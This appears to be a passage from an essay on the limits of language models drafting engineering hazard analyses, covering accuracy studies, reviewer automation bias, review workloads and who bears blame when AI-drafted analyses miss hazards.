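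The study reported that 64% of the answers contained useful information, but it counted an answer if even one word of it was useful. It also found something incorrect in 59% of the answers. Measured by word count, 35% of the text was correct and useful. The share of incorrect words rose from about 11% for the simplest heater to about 36% for the most complex, which was still far simpler than a chemical plant.

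The answer about the inflow valve shows why a reviewer has to read the reasons as well as the conclusion. The "no" was correct, but one of the reasons given was that the valve doesn't affect the temperature of the outgoing water. It does, because cold water coming in cools the tank. An engineer who accepted that reason might see no danger in the valve staying shut while the heater is on.

Later tests also found that experts had a lot to correct. Siddique, Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas (2024) found that about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 produced needed an expert's correction. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied STPA with ChatGPT to a car's automatic emergency brake and to a system for managing electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT may be inadequate without human intervention, although the abstract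 of the later journal version adds that a carefully designed process could outperform human experts. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and a second method on their own, and found weaknesses in both models' analyses.

The lowest scores are for the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a chemical industry method in which a team goes through a plant section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to quantities such as flow and pressure. According to Siddique, *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) tested whether four leading models could do this on their own, and only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. A reviewer would therefore have to reject at least 63 of every 100. At the chemical plant, the guide words alone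 might have helped more than the language model, because applying "reverse" to "flow" would have made an engineer consider the hazard that the draft left out.

### Newer models on car hazards

Most of the models in those tests are now old. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on hazard analysis for cars. They collected 3,000 cases from industrial projects and used 1,000 for the test. All the cases concern one malfunction, in which the car produces drive force that the driver didn't ask for. For each case, the model received details such as the road layout, the weather and the vehicles' speeds. It had to describe the hazard and rate its severity, exposure and controllability as ISO 26262 requires. Those ratings give the hazard either an ASIL or the class QM, which means that ordinary quality management can handle it.

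GPT-5.5 did best at assigning risk classes, with a macro-F1 score of 0.261 on a scale from 0 to 1. This score combines the share of hazards in each class that the model found with the share of its choices of that class that were right, and it gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. GPT-5.5 chose the right class in 41.5% of cases. Disagreement among experts explains little of the error, because two engineers independently reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations. A crude set of rules, one of which gave every case with a pedestrian or cyclist the highest severity, beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompting method.

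Underrating a hazard is more dangerous than overrating it, because the class determines how much safety work follows. When the prompt included three worked examples, the nine models rated as QM 14.9% of the hazards that should have received an ASIL. When Wu and colleagues also asked the models to write out their reasoning first, that share rose to 41.0%. For ASIL C, the highest class in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. A supervisor might well trust a draft more because it includes reasoning, but in this study that trust would be misplaced.

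Other errors overstated the risk. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The experts thought the driver could probably avoid a collision and arrived at ASIL B, but the model gave the worst controllability rating and arrived at ASIL D. That error would have cost the company money without endangering anyone.

Wu and colleagues conclude that models describe hazards better than they rate them, but their scores support this only in part. The models nearly always identified the people at risk, but the best score for matching the experts' account of how the accident would happen was 0.2 out of 1. Another language model assigned these scores, and its scoring agreed closely with that of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs. The comparison with the experts may sometimes be too strict. In one example, the researchers fault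 a model for leaving out that the road ran downhill, although the printed scenario doesn't mention a slope.

The results still show a supervisor where to look for errors. The models often dropped details such as bends, slippery surfaces and poor visibility, and they misjudged how well a driver could react. Models newer than these nine may do better, but a company would have to test them on its own kind of hazard to know.

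### Few tests count the missing hazards

Most of these figures measure mistakes in what the models wrote, so a draft in which every row is valid could score perfectly and still omit a fatal hazard.

Some of the tests were unlikely to reveal omissions by the model. Diemert and Weber worked through STPA's guide words themselves and asked about each command in turn, so the model never had to decide what to ask. They also told it that their list of dangerous events was complete, because in earlier trials it had raised others, such as the water freezing. Wu and colleagues told the models which malfunction to consider. In these experiments, people had already chosen what to examine, which was the step the engineer at the chemical plant most needed help with.

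*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. The recurring problems it lists include missed rare hazards, duplicate entries and generic entries. It also notes that many studies use public examples, which may have been in the models' training data. A model trained on a published analysis of a system will look better on that system than on a plant nobody has written about. Most approaches include an expert, but many papers don't clearly define what the expert has to do.

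*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used a language model to generate scenarios for its own STPA. It warns that this help can skew which scenarios people consider, and presents the results as candidates rather than a complete list.

### What is known about the reviewers

No controlled study appears to have measured how many hazards practising safety engineers find when they review an AI-drafted analysis. Siddique calls for one that records how engineers working under different arrangements divide their effort and what they discover independently. In a simple experiment, researchers could give half of a group of engineers a plant description and the other half the same description with an AI draft, allow both the same time, and count how many hazards from a hidden list each half found.

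The nearest evidence comes from research on automation bias in other settings. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that complacency about automation comes from how people allocate attention, not from carelessness alone. If so, telling engineers to concentrate harder, or making them aware of the bias as Article 14 requires, will have only a limited effect.

Accountability seems to help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites 1996 experimental work by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. This supports the use of seals and signatures, since an engineer who could lose a licence has a strong reason to check. But checking the entries in a hazard table more thoroughly doesn't necessarily reveal a hazard that is missing from it.

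Dell'Acqua, who ran the experiment with recruiters, later took part in a field experiment with 758 consultants. Siddique reports that AI assistance lowered their performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond what the AI system could do well. The consultants were professionals doing work much like their own, so the result is more relevant than one from a laboratory game. But they weren't reviewing hazard analyses, and a safety engineer may be more suspicious by training. The experiment suggests only that skilled people can fail to notice when a task exceeds an AI system's abilities.

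A reviewer's skill may also depend on how they learned the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments with developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. According to Bodkin and colleagues, AI use impaired the developers' understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly faster on average. Reviewers need those abilities. The finding concerns people learning something new, so it is more worrying for a nuclear operator's recruits than for engineers who have written safety cases for twenty years. It doesn't show whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have.

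### Siddique's competence shadow

Siddique uses the term "competence shadow" for the way an AI draft narrows its reviewer's thinking until the reviewer overlooks the same things the model did. The paper divides competence in safety engineering into five parts: knowledge of the technology, knowledge of the standards, experience of how systems fail in use, understanding of the setting, and judgement. Language models do best on knowledge of the standards. In Siddique's example, a model analysing a home-care robot for elderly people concentrates on mechanical failures and collisions. It misses the possibility that a user with dementia won't respond to a warning, and a reviewer who starts from the draft may miss it too.

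The paper compares four ways of dividing the work.

| Arrangement | Share of safety issues found |
|---|---|
| The model drafts and one engineer reviews | 68% |
| Three engineers and the model work separately, and a lead engineer combines the results | 88% |
| Engineers do all the safety reasoning, and the model handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| An engineer analyses first, and the model then looks for gaps | 90% |

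As in the steering example, an engineer working alone finds 85% of the issues and the model finds 65%. If reading the draft didn't make the engineer any worse at finding issues, they would find 85% of the 35% the model missed, and the two together would find 95%. Siddique then applies the four effects from the steering example. The draft's narrower framing reduces the total to 89%. Spending most of the review on checking existing rows reduces it to 72%, doubt about findings that aren't in the model's draft to 70%, and a 40% cut in time to 68%.

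So the 68% depends mainly on the assumption about checking. Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60 to 70% of their effort verifying what the model wrote and uses 70% in the calculation, but this value, like the others, is assumed. Using 60% instead raises the result only to 69%. If checking took nothing away from the search for missing hazards, the result would be 75%, still worse than the engineer working alone. An experiment that timed reviewers could settle this part of the argument fairly cheaply.

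The 88% for independent analysis needs a closer look because it assumes three engineers, whereas the 68% assumes one. Siddique's formula for it is

1 − *ρb* − (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *q*)^*k*(1 − *a*)

where *k* is the number of engineers, *q* the share of issues each finds and *a* the share the model finds. The term *ρb* stands for blind spots that everyone shares, and Siddique sets it at 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. No number of engineers can therefore find more than 88%.

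With one engineer, the formula gives 84%, less than the 85% the engineer finds alone. That can't be right, since adding the model's findings can't shorten the engineer's list. It happens because the formula deducts shared blind spots from the combined result but not from the 85%.

A fairer comparison gives both arrangements three engineers and the full time. Three engineers who review the model's draft would then find 78%, while three who work separately would find 88%, so the advantage of independent analysis falls from 20 points to 10. The model adds very little to the 88%, because the same formula gives almost 88% for the three engineers without any AI.

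Few companies will pay for the more expensive arrangement on every project. The cheaper one, in which the engineer goes first and the model then looks for gaps, does as well in these calculations. The case for it is based on reasoning and on experiments in other fields, because nobody has yet tested the arrangements against each other with working engineers.

### When drafts arrive faster than people can read them

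Even a reviewer with a good method needs time to use it. The best evidence on this comes from ordinary business software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 code changes proposed by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI.

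The company reached its target after ten months. The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated AI review grew from about 19% to about 84%.

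The next table applies those shares to every 100 changes in the earlier period. The results are approximate because the shares and the volume may not start from the same months.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Commented on by a person | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

The reviewers as a group commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that nobody read grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled.

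The evidence on quality is mixed. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. He and colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss incidents, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. The measures would be even less reassuring for safety-critical software. If a change introduced a fault in the cabin pressure module that appeared only when a sensor sent an invalid reading, developers might have no reason to undo it for years.

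Reviewers seem to have still engaged with the AI-written changes they had time for. These changes drew about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

An aircraft company that follows DO-178C can't leave a third of its code unreviewed unless it qualifies a tool to do the checking. Silent approvals are more likely to increase there, since they leave every required signature in place. The company could watch for this by tracking how often each reviewer rejects or changes something. If a reviewer's workload doubles and the number of corrections stays the same, either the drafts have become much better or the reviewer is checking less carefully. The company could find out which by removing a few known hazards from drafts and seeing whether the reviewer notices they are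 missing.

### Can an AI tool check its own analysis?

Some researchers want to reduce the supervisor's workload by having the tool check itself. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built an STPA tool around a language model and then applied STPA to the tool. They found hazards such as a report going out with unresolved errors, or two analyses coming from different versions of a model without any notice. They derived rules for the tool from these hazards, and most of the tool's checks enforce those rules automatically.

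A language model first lists the losses and hazards and maps who controls what. The tool then creates an empty slot for each way each command on the map could be unsafe. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. Eight automatic checks look for problems such as vague wording, references to unverified standards and missing links between a hazard and its safeguard. If a check fails, the tool won't produce a PDF or email the report unless the engineer overrides the block and gives a reason, which the tool records.

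This would spare the supervisor the tedious work of checking whether the draft covered all the ways each command could go wrong, and the records would help an engineer in North Carolina show responsible charge. But a person would still have to do the harder part of the review. If the tool had analysed the chemical plant, it would have created a slot for the pump stopping too soon, and the model might have filled it with "not applicable, because flow to the reactor simply ceases". That answer is wrong, but it is clear and specific, and none of the eight checks tests the chemistry, so the report would have gone out.

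The slots are also only as complete as the map, which the model wrote freely. If the map omits a valve, the tool creates no slots for it.

A more complete analysis also gives the reviewer more to read. In tests on several systems, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. At ten minutes each, the longest list would take a reviewer more than 30 hours. That excludes time spent checking the slots marked "not applicable", which may contain the worst omissions.

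Tetteh and colleagues can also run a second model and compare the two analyses to show the engineer where the models disagree. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence, because different models tend to make similar mistakes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found a related pattern in scientific peer review, with the help of 45 scientists. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for an AI reviewer and a human reviewer. The points that only AI reviewers raised were correct 81.8% of the time.

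If engineering reviews follow the same pattern, one AI reviewer alongside a person would add a useful second view, but a third or fourth AI reviewer would add much less. A supervisor would still have to decide which of the extra points were right, and would do best to list their own points before reading them.

### The moral crumple zone

If supervisors can't reliably catch an AI tool's errors, holding them responsible may be unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for an accident they had little control over, which protects the company behind the system and the system's reputation. A moral crumple zone is similar to a liability sink, but it covers public and professional blame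 as well as legal liability.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel indicated only whether the valve had received power, and the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. A signature on an AI-drafted hazard analysis can similarly mislead managers, who may take it to mean that the review worked when it shows only that the draft reached a reviewer.

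One could reply that a supervisor who can refuse to sign has control. Control room operators have to act within minutes on what the panel shows, whereas an engineer can put a draft aside, do the calculations and send it back, or not use it at all. On this view, an engineer who signs without checking has made a choice and should answer for it, as Engineer A did for the groundwater plans.

The reply is a good one when the engineer can really refuse, which takes more than a formal right to say no. The engineer must be able to refuse on the grounds that there hasn't been time to check the draft. If the company accepts a refusal only when the engineer can point to an error, the engineer has no defence against the hazards that are hardest to see. The engineer must also understand the work well enough to have done it without the model, or a refusal would be little better than a guess.

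Responsibility also depends on who controls the method. An engineer who is free to list the hazards before opening the AI draft, but starts with the draft to save an afternoon, has little reason to blame the competence shadow for missed hazards. But if the employer requires everyone to start from the draft and sets the schedule on that basis, the manager who designed the process has at least as much control over what gets missed as the person who signs.

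There should also be evidence that a careful reviewer can catch the errors. Suppose a company removes 30 known hazards from finished analyses, gives its best engineers a full day for each review, and finds that they restore only 12. If the company changes nothing and one of those engineers later misses a fatal hazard, she has done no worse than it had reason to expect. The company needed a better process, and it mostly gained someone to blame by having her sign the review.

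Bodkin and colleagues found that human reviewers in leading open-source AI projects were writing less comment per line of code than before. For companies that use AI to build AI systems, they propose a test of whether the people who approve AI-written work understand it. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody could, the company would have to stop that work, and any release that depended on it, until someone did.

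The idea would suit safety engineering, although nobody has yet shown that it reduces errors. An auditor who only asked about the rows in the hazard table would learn whether the engineer had read them. At the chemical plant, an auditor would have learned more by closing the table, pointing to each pump on the drawing and asking what happens when it stops.
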